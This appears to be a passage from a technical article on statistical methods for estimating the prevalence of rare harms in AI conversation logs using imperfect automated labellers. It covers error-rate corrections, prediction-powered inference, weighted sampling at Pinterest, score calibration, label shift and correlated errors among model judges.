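Providers have to estimate s and f from a validation sample, and a corrected figure is only as reliable as those estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes this uncertainty. If M is the measured prevalence among n conversations, and the validation sample holds m₀ non-cases and m₁ true cases, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

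[M(1 − M)/n + (1 − P)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + P² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this expression. Inside the brackets, the M term accounts for random variation in which conversations were counted, the f term for uncertainty in the false positive rate, and the s term for uncertainty in the sensitivity.

For labeller B, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. With ten million conversations, the M term alone would give a margin of 0.007 percentage points. Sensitivity matters little because its term is multiplied by P², which is one millionth. Suppose the provider estimated the false positive rate from 2,000 harmless conversations and found 20 wrong flags. Chance alone could easily have produced 11 or 29. The margin is then about 0.5 percentage points, and the interval runs from below zero to about 0.6%. The provider could say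 that the harm is probably rarer than 0.6%, but not whether the labeller had detected any of it.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing this margin to 0.05 points, a tenth of its current size, would take about 190,000 harmless conversations with reference labels.

When a labeller makes no mistakes in the validation sample, the basic formula estimates its false positive rate as zero and wrongly shows no uncertainty in that estimate. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one correct and one incorrect label to the counts used to estimate each error rate. This matters for rare harms, because a labeller that wrongly flags none of 2,000 harmless conversations could still have a false positive rate of 0.15%.

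Lee and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed number of human labels between true cases and non-cases. The rarer the category appears to be, the larger the share of labels that should go to non-cases. For labeller B, their rule calls for labelling about 29 harmless conversations for every true case.

They tested the interval in simulations of a labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, using 1,000 test items and 200 validation items. Intervals around the uncorrected figure almost never contained the true value, except at a few prevalences where the labeller's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

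### A figure that barely changes

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the correction to a common category. Agent skills are downloadable packages of instructions and code that teach an AI agent a task. An automated scanner flagged 8,126 of 31,132 skills, or 26.1%, as containing at least one security weakness. Two security researchers then labelled 200 skills by hand. The scanner had flagged 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and passed 129 of the other 137, which gives a sensitivity of 82.5% and a false positive rate of 5.8%. The corrected prevalence is 26.5%.

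The change is small partly because the scanner has a low false positive rate, the reason Liu and colleagues give, and partly because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. At a prevalence near 26%, wrong flags add about 4.3 points to the estimate and missed cases remove about 4.6. If only 1% of skills were vulnerable, the same scanner would flag 6.6% of all skills.

The correction also adds noise. Liu and colleagues give an interval of 23.1% to 30.2%, and the formula from Lee and colleagues gives a wider one, about 21% to 32%. Both intervals are far wider than the 0.4-point change. The epidemiologist Matthias Greiner pointed out in 2003 that a corrected figure can be further from the truth than the raw one, and that could easily be so in this case. The main benefit of the calculation here is a realistic margin of error.

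### A figure that falls below zero

The RAND study by McBain and colleagues found that 4.90% of WildChat conversations touched on mental health under its broad definition. It reported a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95% but did not correct the 4.90%. Putting those rates into the formula gives (4.90% − 5%) / (0.87 − 0.05), or about −0.1%.

Prevalence cannot be negative, so those rates cannot both be exactly right for the whole collection under the broad definition. The table shows how the corrected figure changes with the false positive rate if sensitivity stays at 87%.

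| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 3.4% |
| 3% | 2.3% |
| 4% | 1.1% |
| 5% | −0.1% |

Chance could explain the negative result. The validation sample held roughly 330 conversations that were not about mental health, too few to distinguish a false positive rate of 5% from one of 3%. If the false positive rate were actually 3%, the true prevalence would be about 2.3%, less than half the published figure.

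But chance does not explain why the classifier flagged a much larger share of the validation sample than of the whole collection. If the 5% figure does not describe the classifier's errors under the broad definition, any value in the table is possible. The article does not discuss the mismatch, and further details of the classifier are in a supplement.

The published rates clearly don't apply to the narrow definition, under which the classifier flagged 0.21%. There the correction would give −5.8%.

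### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a different method in 2023, called prediction-powered inference, or PPI. It doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and the false positive rate, but the validation sample must be a random sample of the log whose prevalence the provider wants to know. It works as follows:

1. The labeller labels the whole log, which gives the measured prevalence.
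2. Reviewers give reference labels to a random sample of the log.
3. The analyst calculates how far the labeller's flag rate in that sample is from the true share.
4. The analyst corrects the measured prevalence of the log by that difference.

In symbols, with R for the share of true cases in the validation sample according to the reference labels,

estimate = M(log) + [R − M(sample)].

The earlier labeller, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, flagged 12.5% of a validation sample of 1,000 conversations when 10% were true cases, so its flag rate was 2.5 percentage points too high. If it flags 11% of the log, PPI subtracts those 2.5 points and gives an estimate of 8.5%.

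A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ (lambda), which controls how much the labeller's output can change the estimate:

estimate = R + λ × [M(log) − M(sample)].

Setting λ to 0 uses only the reference labels, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest variance. When the log is much larger than the sample, this λ is the share of true cases among flagged conversations minus their share among unflagged ones, which here is 64% minus 2.3%, or 0.62. The log's flag rate is 1.5 points lower than the sample's, so the estimate falls by 0.62 × 1.5 points, from 10% to 9.1%.

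The Rogan–Gladen correction fits the same pattern. Fiedler proves that it is equivalent to setting λ to 1/(s − f), which is 1.33 in this example. The four results are:

| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels only | 0 | 10.0% | ±1.9 |
| PPI++ | 0.62 | 9.1% | ±1.4 |
| PPI | 1 | 8.5% | ±1.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.33 | 8.0% | ±2.0 |

The methods treat the gap between the two flag rates differently. If the sample is random, the gap arose by chance. The sample has a higher flag rate than the log, so it probably also contains a few too many true cases, and PPI++ adjusts for this. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not assume that the sample and the log have the same prevalence, so it treats the whole gap as a real difference between them. This makes it less precise than PPI++ when the sample is random, but it can still be right when the sample is not.

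Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, unless the labeller is perfect. They also describe an estimator based on the efficient influence function, which statisticians use to find the most precise estimate the data allow. For yes-or-no labels, the analyst replaces each flag with 0.64 and each non-flag with 0.023, the shares of true cases among flagged and unflagged items in the validation sample, and averages these values over the log. This gives 0.11 × 0.64 + 0.89 × 0.023, or 9.1%, the same as PPI++.

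The two estimators can differ when the labeller returns a score. PPI++ still uses a single weight, while the influence-function estimator can estimate a separate share of true cases for each score. That helps if, for example, conversations rated 4 are only slightly more likely to be true cases than those rated 3, but those rated 5 almost always are.

### Why rare harms are different

In the last table, the Rogan–Gladen margin was slightly wider than the margin from the reference labels alone. For a rare harm, the difference is much greater. The next table gives approximate figures for the same methods applied to labeller B, assuming that reviewers check randomly chosen conversations from the log.

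| Method | Margin with 2,000 checked, in points | Conversations needed for ±0.05 points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.49 | 190,000 |
| PPI | ±0.44 | 150,000 |
| Reference labels only | ±0.14 | 15,000 |
| PPI++ | ±0.13 | 14,000 |

If reviewers labelled 15,000 random conversations and counted the true cases, their estimate would be as precise as the one the Rogan–Gladen correction gives with 190,000. Labeller B wrongly flags so many conversations that its output adds very little information about prevalence. PPI++ therefore sets λ to 0.08, which nearly removes the labeller from the estimate, so the result is only slightly better than using the reference labels alone.

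The margins of error for 2,000 conversations are rough because such a sample would contain two true cases on average, and about 14% of the time it would contain none. Choosing which conversations to check can improve the estimate more than changing the formula.

Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting an automated labeller's estimate gives a more precise result than a direct count using the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise only when the true prevalence is between about 17% and 83%. If both are below about 85%, it is never more precise. They then tested seven language models as judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven was accurate enough for the correction to beat a direct count, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on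 an easier benchmark.

This comparison assumes that the provider collects new reference labels for each estimate. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more attractive if the provider can use existing labels.

### How the methods performed in tests

Chen and colleagues simulated labellers with sensitivities and specificities between 60% and 80%, for true prevalences from 10% to 90%. Each simulated dataset had 2,000 items, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. The uncorrected prevalence estimate was often far off, and its intervals usually excluded the true prevalence. PPI, PPI++ and the influence-function estimator all had little bias, and their intervals contained the true prevalence about as often as intended. The intervals from PPI++ and the influence-function estimator were typically 35–55% narrower than those from PPI.

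Rogan–Gladen did worst of the corrections. With 20 human labels it was noticeably biased, and with the least accurate labeller its intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. For that labeller s − f is 0.2, so dividing by it multiplies every error by five.

Results on real votes from Chatbot Arena were similar. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge between 414 and 494 comparisons for each of three pairs of models, and treated a random tenth of the human votes as the validation sample. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate had these average widths, in percentage points:

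- PPI++ and the influence-function estimator: 27 to 30
- PPI: 35 to 44
- Rogan–Gladen: 76 to 96

An interval 96 points wide excludes almost no possible values. But even the best methods may have gained little from the judges, because by the standard formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide. The judges predicted the votes poorly, with s − f between 0.14 and 0.46, so they gave any method little information to use.

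The lowest non-zero prevalence that Lee and colleagues simulated was 5%, and Chen and colleagues went no lower than 10%, so these tests provide little direct evidence about misuse or suicidal thoughts. The normal approximations behind the intervals also become less reliable for rarer categories.

### Reusing old validation data

PPI and PPI++ need a new random sample whenever the log changes. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs only the labeller's two error rates, which could in principle be measured on last year's conversations or another product's. A provider could check 16,000 harmless conversations a month and, after a year, have the 190,000 that labeller B requires.

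Lee and colleagues tested this advantage by varying the prevalence in the validation data from 25% to 75%, while keeping the prevalence in the test data at 50% and the labeller's error rates constant. Only the Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased throughout. For a labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, PPI would estimate the test prevalence at 40% if the validation prevalence were 25%, and at 60% if it were 75%.

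The influence-function estimator has the same weakness because it relies on precision, which changes with prevalence. Labeller A, which wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, has a precision of 47% when the true prevalence is 0.1% and 90% when it is 1%, even though its error rates are the same in both cases.

Reuse therefore depends on whether the error rates stay the same, which they may not if the language, subject or style of the conversations changes. If a provider borrows rates s and f but the real ones are s + Δs and f + Δf, Fiedler's formula for the resulting bias can be written as

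bias = [P × Δs + (1 − P) × Δf] / (s − f).

For a rare harm, P is close to zero, so the bias is roughly Δf / (s − f). Suppose labeller B wrongly flags 1.0% of harmless conversations in WildChat but 1.2% in the provider's own log. The measured prevalence would be 1.29%, and correcting it with the WildChat rate would give 0.32%, about three times the true prevalence. If B wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless conversations in the log instead, the corrected estimate would be slightly negative. A few hundred human labels are too few to detect a difference of 0.2 points.

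Using a sensitivity measured on other data is less risky. In the earlier example of a classifier for suicidal thoughts, sensitivity was 80% on public data and 55% in the provider's log. If the classifier made no false positives, correcting the log's estimate with the 80% figure would leave it about 31% too low, compared with a threefold error for labeller B.

Fiedler also measured what borrowed rates do to the earlier comparison of two AI models' exam answers. The models were Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and the borrowed rates came only from Qwen's answers. On biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. The results with Mistral Large as the judge were:

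| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, rates borrowed from Qwen | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate data for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Using the borrowed rates more than doubled the estimate's error and produced an interval that fell well outside the true value. Using separate rates avoided this false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overestimated its lead. None of these methods produced a good estimate, because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

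Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each model before sharing error rates, and checking whether the difference between models could be zero. This test would have found a clear difference for biology, but not for the mathematics questions, where the interval for the difference included zero. Yet on the mathematics questions, correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, about twice its deficit in the raw labels, when the two models were almost equal.

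For rare harms, s − f is probably the wrong quantity to check. If labeller B's false positive rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, s − f falls only from 0.890 to 0.888, but the corrected prevalence triples. A provider should instead compare the false positive rates and check whether any plausible difference is small relative to the prevalence it hopes to measure.

Fiedler also proposes that anyone publishing a corrected figure name the method, give the labeller's error rates with intervals, and state whether the validation data came from elsewhere. Without error rates, outsiders cannot correct figures like OpenAI's 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania.

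### Errors that no correction removes

All these methods treat the reference labels as the truth. Suppose a harm occurs in 0.1% of conversations, and reviewers recognise every true case but also mislabel 0.1% of harmless conversations as cases. A direct count of their labels would give about 0.2%. PPI and PPI++ would give the same answer, and so would Rogan–Gladen if the labeller's mistakes were unrelated to the reviewers'. Checking more conversations would narrow the interval around 0.2% without bringing the estimate closer to the true 0.1%. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers either agree or settle their disputes by a fixed procedure, and leave disagreement between reviewers to future work.

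A vague definition causes a different problem, because there may be no single number to estimate. In the agent-skills study, a "vulnerability" could be code that steals passwords or just a failure to specify a software library's version. Of all the skills, 5.2% had the most serious patterns and 12.8% had only minor ones. Some flagged skills were security-testing tools, which have to read credentials to do their job. Error rates can't be used to decide whether these tools should count, but excluding them lowered the prevalence from 26.1% to 24.8%, a change three times as large as the Rogan–Gladen correction.

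A correction also can't recover what was never in the data. Of the skills Liu and colleagues first found on the marketplaces, 17.3% had already been deleted when they tried to collect them, possibly because someone had noticed they were malicious. The 26.5% figure describes only the skills that were left. Logs that leave out deleted chats or banned accounts have the same limit.

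## Sampling and calibrated scores when harm is rare

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains about one true case. Checking only flagged conversations leaves out the cases the labeller missed. A provider can reduce both problems by checking suspicious conversations more often than the rest and recording how much more often.

### Sampling with unequal probabilities

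Suppose a log holds 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are true cases, and a labeller gives each conversation a risk score from 0 to 1. Reviewers check half of the conversations that score above 0.5 and 1% of the rest.

| | Score above 0.5 | Score below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| True cases | 80 | 20 |
| Chance of being checked | 1/2 | 1/100 |
| Conversations checked | 500 | 990 |
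| True cases found, on average | 40 | 0.2 |
| Cases that each find represents | 2 | 100 |
| Estimated cases, on average | 80 | 20 |

About 2.7% of the checked conversations are true cases, far above the real rate of 0.1%, because the reviewers looked mostly where cases were likely. To remove this bias, the analyst counts each case found as 1 divided by its chance of being checked. A case from the high-scoring group counts as 2 and one from the low-scoring group as 100, which gives the correct total of 100 cases on average. Poor scores make the estimate less precise, but it stays right on average as long as every conversation has some chance of being checked and the analyst knows that chance.

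The estimate from a single sample can still be well off. About 82% of the time, the reviewers find no case in the low-scoring group, and the estimate is around 0.08%. If they find one, it rises to around 0.18%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 cases with low scores. Even so, a purely random sample would need about 4,600 conversations, rather than 1,490, to be as precise.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

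Dobi and colleagues have used this kind of sampling at Pinterest every day for more than a year. Their system measures posts on a social platform, not conversations with an AI. Its prevalence figure is the share of views that went to posts breaking a particular policy, so a post with 10,000 views counts as much as 10,000 posts with one view each. The system works as follows:

1. Each post that anyone viewed that day gets a weight, which is its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's enforcement models. Posts without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, and a small constant keeps every weight above zero.
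2. The system draws a random sample in which a post's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.
3. A language model that can process images and text labels each sampled post, following a policy description that specialists have reviewed.
4. The analysts divide each result by the post's chance of selection and calculate the prevalence.

The risk scores affect only which posts the system samples. A post with a score of 0.8 is ten times as likely to be sampled as an equally popular post with a score of 0.08, but it counts a tenth as much in the estimate. Changes in the enforcement models should therefore affect the estimate's precision but not its average value. In a simulation where the scores became much worse at identifying violations, the margin of error grew by 63%, while the average estimate moved by less than 0.3% of its value.

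Across three policy areas, this sampling produced 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violating posts as sampling by views alone. Relying too heavily on the scores would undo the benefit. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the scores to the fourth power. A fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the margin of error was 2.9 times as wide as with ordinary scores because a few low-scoring posts with very large weights dominated each estimate.

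The system uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy area, which is typically enough to detect a week-to-week change of 5–6.5% in prevalence four times out of five. Dobi and colleagues' formula requires at least 530 violating items in each day's sample to detect a 6.5% change. For a harm in 0.1% of conversations, a chatbot provider that sampled at random would have to label about 530,000 conversations a day to find that many. An elevenfold gain would reduce this to about 47,000. Both numbers are best cases, because the formula assumes that errors on different days are unrelated. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, labelling decisions and changes in subject matter cause more of the daily variation than sampling does.

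### Human checks and the rule for correcting errors

Before Pinterest publishes a new measurement internally, it compares the language model's results with the majority label of three human reviewers. After that, people check a random subset of each day's sample. Because this subset comes from the same sampling design, analysts can weight it the same way to estimate the model's error rates across all views. A hand-picked validation sample could give the wrong rates if the model makes more mistakes on risky or popular posts.

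Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, describe a separate set of posts with reference labels from policy specialists. To expand the set, they use a model to predict how closely each candidate resembles the posts already in it, and the specialists label the least similar ones. For adult content, the set has similar numbers of violations and harmless posts. The set helps expose weaknesses and compare labellers, but error rates measured on it do not apply to ordinary traffic.

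Pinterest normally reports the measured prevalence without correction. Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. The first condition alone is too loose, because a rise in the false positive rate from zero to a tenth of measured prevalence would make prevalence appear to grow by about 11%, well above the 5–6.5% change the system can detect.

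When a harm is rare, it is hard to show that the correction can be skipped. Labeller A from the earlier example would clearly need it, because its false positive rate is 0.1% and its measured prevalence is only 0.19%. If the measured prevalence were 0.1%, the correction could be skipped only if the false positive rate were below 0.01%. To be 95% confident of that, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 harmless conversations and find no wrong flags. They would also have to read private chats, whereas Pinterest's reviewers look at posts that other users have already seen.

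### Single models and a panel of three

Dobi and colleagues also compared individual language models with the majority vote of three. The table shows how each differs, in percentage points, from a single trained reviewer who is not a policy specialist. The specialists' labels are the reference.

| Labeller | Sensitivity, area A | False positive rate, area A | Sensitivity, area B | False positive rate, area B |
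|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three models | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |

In area A, the panel made as few false positives as the two strictest models and caught more violations than either. In area B, it came close to the single human reviewer on both measures, though GPT-5.4 alone had a lower false positive rate. Three human reviewers did better than one on every measure.

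Gemini alone had a higher F1 score than the panel in both areas. But F1 on a set where violations are common is a poor guide to measuring a rare harm, because Gemini's extra false positives would then probably hurt the measurement more than its extra sensitivity would help.

### Turning scores into probabilities

Analysts can also estimate prevalence directly from scores if the scores are calibrated. A labeller is calibrated if about 30% of the conversations it scores 0.3 are true cases, about 90% of those it scores 0.9, and so on. The next table splits the high-scoring group from the sampling example in two and compares scores with the truth.

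| Score range | Average score | Conversations | True cases | Share that are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 0.90 | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.60 | 800 | 30 | 3.75% |
| Below 0.5 | 0.02 | 99,000 | 20 | 0.02% |

A reliability diagram plots the last column against the average score. This labeller's points all lie below the diagonal, which marks perfect calibration, so its scores are too high.

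Expected calibration error summarises the diagram in one number. For each score range, the analyst takes the gap between the average score and the true share, ignoring its sign, and then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of conversations:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |average score in b − true share in b|.

Here b is a score range, n_b is the number of conversations in it, and n is the total number of conversations. Some researchers square the gaps instead. This labeller's error is 0.025, which looks small because nearly all conversations are harmless and have low scores.

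To repair the scores, an analyst needs reference labels for a sample of conversations. The simplest method replaces each score with the share of true cases in its range. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, describe two common alternatives. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × score + b))),

and chooses a and b to match the labels as well as possible. Isotonic regression drops the assumption of an S-shape and requires only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It can follow more irregular patterns, but with few true cases it can also follow noise.

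The calibration sample can include extra high-scoring conversations without causing bias, as long as conversations are chosen at random within each score range. However, calibration does not solve the problem of missed cases. In the sampling example, reviewers who checked 990 low-scoring conversations would usually find no true cases and would estimate the share of true cases in that group as zero.

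### Counting flags or summing probabilities

In the example, counting every score above 0.5 as a flag gives a prevalence of 1.0%, ten times the true figure. Adding up the raw scores overestimates it even more, at 2.6%, because the 99,000 low-scoring conversations contribute 0.02 each, or 1,980 cases. If the analyst first replaces each score with the calibrated probability for its range, the sum is 50 + 30 + 20 = 100 cases, or 0.1%.

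When raw scores are summed to estimate a category's share of conversations, the error in that share is at most the expected calibration error, and it reaches that limit when all the scores are too high, as they are here. An expected calibration error of 0.025 is therefore excellent for a category that covers half of all conversations but useless for one that covers 0.1%.

Summing calibrated probabilities lets the provider reuse the calibration for other months or groups of users without new labels. It adds little if the provider wants only one figure for the log its reviewers sampled, because a weighted count of their labels gives the same answer. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest reuses a calibration in this way for about 100 product experiments a day. Pinterest estimates the share of true cases in each score range from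 the daily labels, then calculates a prevalence for each group in an experiment from the number of its views in each range. In about 300 checks, the method's 95% interval contained the figure from direct labelling by a language model 92% of the time.

The method was less accurate in an experiment that hid high-scoring posts in two categories. Direct labelling showed that prevalence fell by 19% in one category and 24% in the other, while the calibrated scores put the falls at 27% and 36%. Chance may explain part of the gap. It may also have arisen because the filter acted on the same scores that were used to measure its effect. A chatbot provider could likewise overstate its improvement if it blocked high-scoring requests and then judged its success by those scores.

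A shared calibration can also fail for particular subjects. Xu and colleagues note that the same score for AI-generated content can mean different things for posts about art and posts about home decor. A chatbot labeller's score of 0.6 might likewise mean something different in a crime story than in a request for advice.

### When prevalence changes

Even a perfect calibration can become wrong when a harm becomes more or less common. Suppose next month's log also holds 100,000 conversations, but true cases have doubled to 200. True cases and harmless conversations each have the same spread of scores as before. About 250 conversations now score above 0.8, and 100 of them (40%) are true cases, but the old calibration still treats 25% of them as true cases. Summing the old probabilities over the whole log gives a prevalence of 0.114%, a rise of 14%, when the real prevalence has doubled to 0.2%.

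Statisticians call this kind of change label shift. If the analyst knew the new prevalence, correcting each probability would be easy. With odds defined as p / (1 − p), the rule is

new odds = old odds × (odds of new prevalence / odds of old prevalence).

The new prevalence is unknown, but it can be estimated with a method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. The analyst averages the old probabilities to get a first estimate, uses it to adjust every probability, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a better estimate, and repeats the last two steps until the estimate stops changing. In the example, the estimates go from 0.114% to 0.126% to 0.138% and eventually settle at the correct 0.2%.

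The method needs scores that were well calibrated before the change. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first. In simulations for *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025), several prevalence estimators became less accurate, and their intervals less reliable, as calibration worsened.

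The label-shift adjustment also assumes that scores are distributed as before among true cases and among harmless conversations. Suppose instead that the topics people discuss have changed, so that more conversations fall in the high-scoring ranges, but the share of true cases within each range is the same as before. The old calibration would still be correct. If the score counts matched those in the doubled month, the true prevalence would be 0.114%, but the adjustment would report 0.2%. Reviewers cannot tell from the scores alone which change has happened, but they could find out by checking the 250 conversations that score above 0.8. About 62 would be true cases if only the topics had changed, compared with 100 if prevalence had doubled.

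Wu and Resnick simulated both situations. In the first, prevalence rose from 20% to 60% under label shift, but summing a weak classifier's old calibrated probabilities gave an estimate of 24%. In the second, the calibration stayed valid and the true prevalence was 33%, but a method that assumed label shift gave an estimate of 98%. The errors were smaller with a strong classifier, which gave estimates of 53% and 63% when the true figure was about 60%.

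They suggest asking whether the category causes the text or the text causes the category. A disease causes its symptoms, so more illness should produce more of the same symptoms, which fits label shift. A comment is toxic because of how readers react to its words, so calibration may be more stable. By this reasoning, an increase in suicidal users would be closer to label shift, although changes in how people talk about suicide could break that assumption.

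The choice of assumption also matters with real data. Wu and Resnick estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic each week of 2022, using Perspective scores and about 1,150 human-labelled comments per platform from the previous August. Towards the end of the year, Twitter appeared more toxic than Reddit under one assumption and less toxic under the other. The estimates under the two assumptions differed by much more than the sampling error.

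Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, compared a wider range of methods in two settings: film and business reviews where the source of the text changed, and ten other datasets where the prevalence changed. The methods that estimated prevalence best in one setting were among the worst in the other. His samples covered prevalences from 0 to 100%, so the results provide little evidence about how large the errors would be for very rare harms.

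### How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy

An operator can get a score from a prompted language model by asking it to state its confidence in words or numbers, or by reading the probability it assigned to the label it chose. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared both methods on about 1,400 moderation examples, half of them harmful. The models it tested are small by current standards.

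| Model | Calibration error, label probability | Calibration error, stated confidence | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 19% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.040 | 10% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.086 | 15% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.166 | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 85% | 8% |

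All six models were overconfident. Stated confidence was better calibrated than label probability for every model, although label probability was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. OLMo had the lowest calibration error for stated confidence but missed more than half of the harmful items.

Hu then applied temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by one constant for each model. The constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and at 9.0 a probability of 99% becomes 62%. The scaling reduced the calibration error of the label probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any labels. But temperature scaling never moves a probability across 50%, so it can't fix a labeller like the one in the example, where only 25% of the conversations that scored above 0.8 were true cases.

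Newer models can be better calibrated. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 had median calibration errors of 0.066, 0.073 and 0.075, the lowest of 19 language models. The tasks were general text labelling rather than moderation. DeepSeek V3.2, also tested, gave no usable confidence for 55% of the texts. In *ConfidenceBench*, which used more general tasks, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the most accurate of 15 leading models was not the best calibrated.

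Specialised safety models have similar problems. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was among the best classifiers but was often wrong with more than 90% confidence. The best-calibrated model had an average error of 0.0875.

When a harm is rare, all of these errors are too large for analysts to estimate prevalence by summing raw scores, since an error of 0.07 could change the estimate by up to 7 percentage points. Calibrating on a test set where half the examples are harmful does not help unless the analyst also adjusts for prevalence. By the label-shift formula, a score that corresponds to a 90% chance of harm in that test set corresponds to only about a 0.9% chance in a log where one conversation in 1,000 is harmful.

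Confidence can also fail to reveal errors that affect one group more than others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four models on hate speech by changing only the group a sentence mentioned. One model, Hy4, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups. The models were no less confident when they were wrong about women, so sending low-confidence labels to human reviewers would not close the gap. Another model, MiniMax, gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors.

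## Combining several labellers that disagree

A labeller can be confident and wrong, so a provider may run several labellers on the same conversations and combine their labels. The simplest rule is a majority vote, which counts a conversation as a case if more than half of the labellers flag it. Pinterest's panel of three models uses this rule.

### When a majority vote helps

Suppose three labellers each wrongly flag a share f of harmless conversations and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least two of them wrongly flag the same conversation is

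3f²(1 − f) + f³.

If three labellers each have a false positive rate of 1% and make mistakes independently, the majority's false positive rate is about 0.03%. If they always make the same mistakes, it is still 1%. The table shows the effect on a prevalence estimate when each labeller has a sensitivity of 80% and the true prevalence is 0.1%.

| | One labeller | Majority, independent errors | Majority, identical errors |
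|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.03% | 1% |
| Measured prevalence | 1.08% | 0.12% | 1.08% |
| Precision | 7% | 75% | 7% |

Voting can also lower sensitivity. If each labeller detects only 40% of veiled remarks like the tenant's, a majority of three detects 35%, even with independent errors. A provider that worries most about missed cases could instead count every conversation that at least one labeller flags. That would raise sensitivity to 78%, but also the false positive rate to almost 3%.

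Most labellers share some mistakes but not all. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two labellers with false positive rates f₁ and f₂ both flag the same harmless conversation:

f₁f₂ + ρ√[f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)].

Here ρ is the correlation between the labellers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. If two labellers each have a false positive rate of 1% and ρ is 0.2, they would both wrongly flag the same 0.21% of harmless conversations, 21 times as many as if their errors were independent. A majority vote of three such labellers would have a false positive rate between 0.21% and 0.62%, depending on how often all three make the same mistake. The vote would therefore reduce false positives by a factor of 1.6 to 5 relative to a single labeller, compared with a factor of 34 if the errors were independent.

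### How often language models make the same mistakes

Recent studies have found correlations well above 0.2. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot answers. Both studies convert the average correlation into an effective number of labellers:

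effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation],

where k is the actual number.

| Labellers | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven companies (Kohli) | Relation between two sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | Better of two answers | 0.21 | 3.5 |
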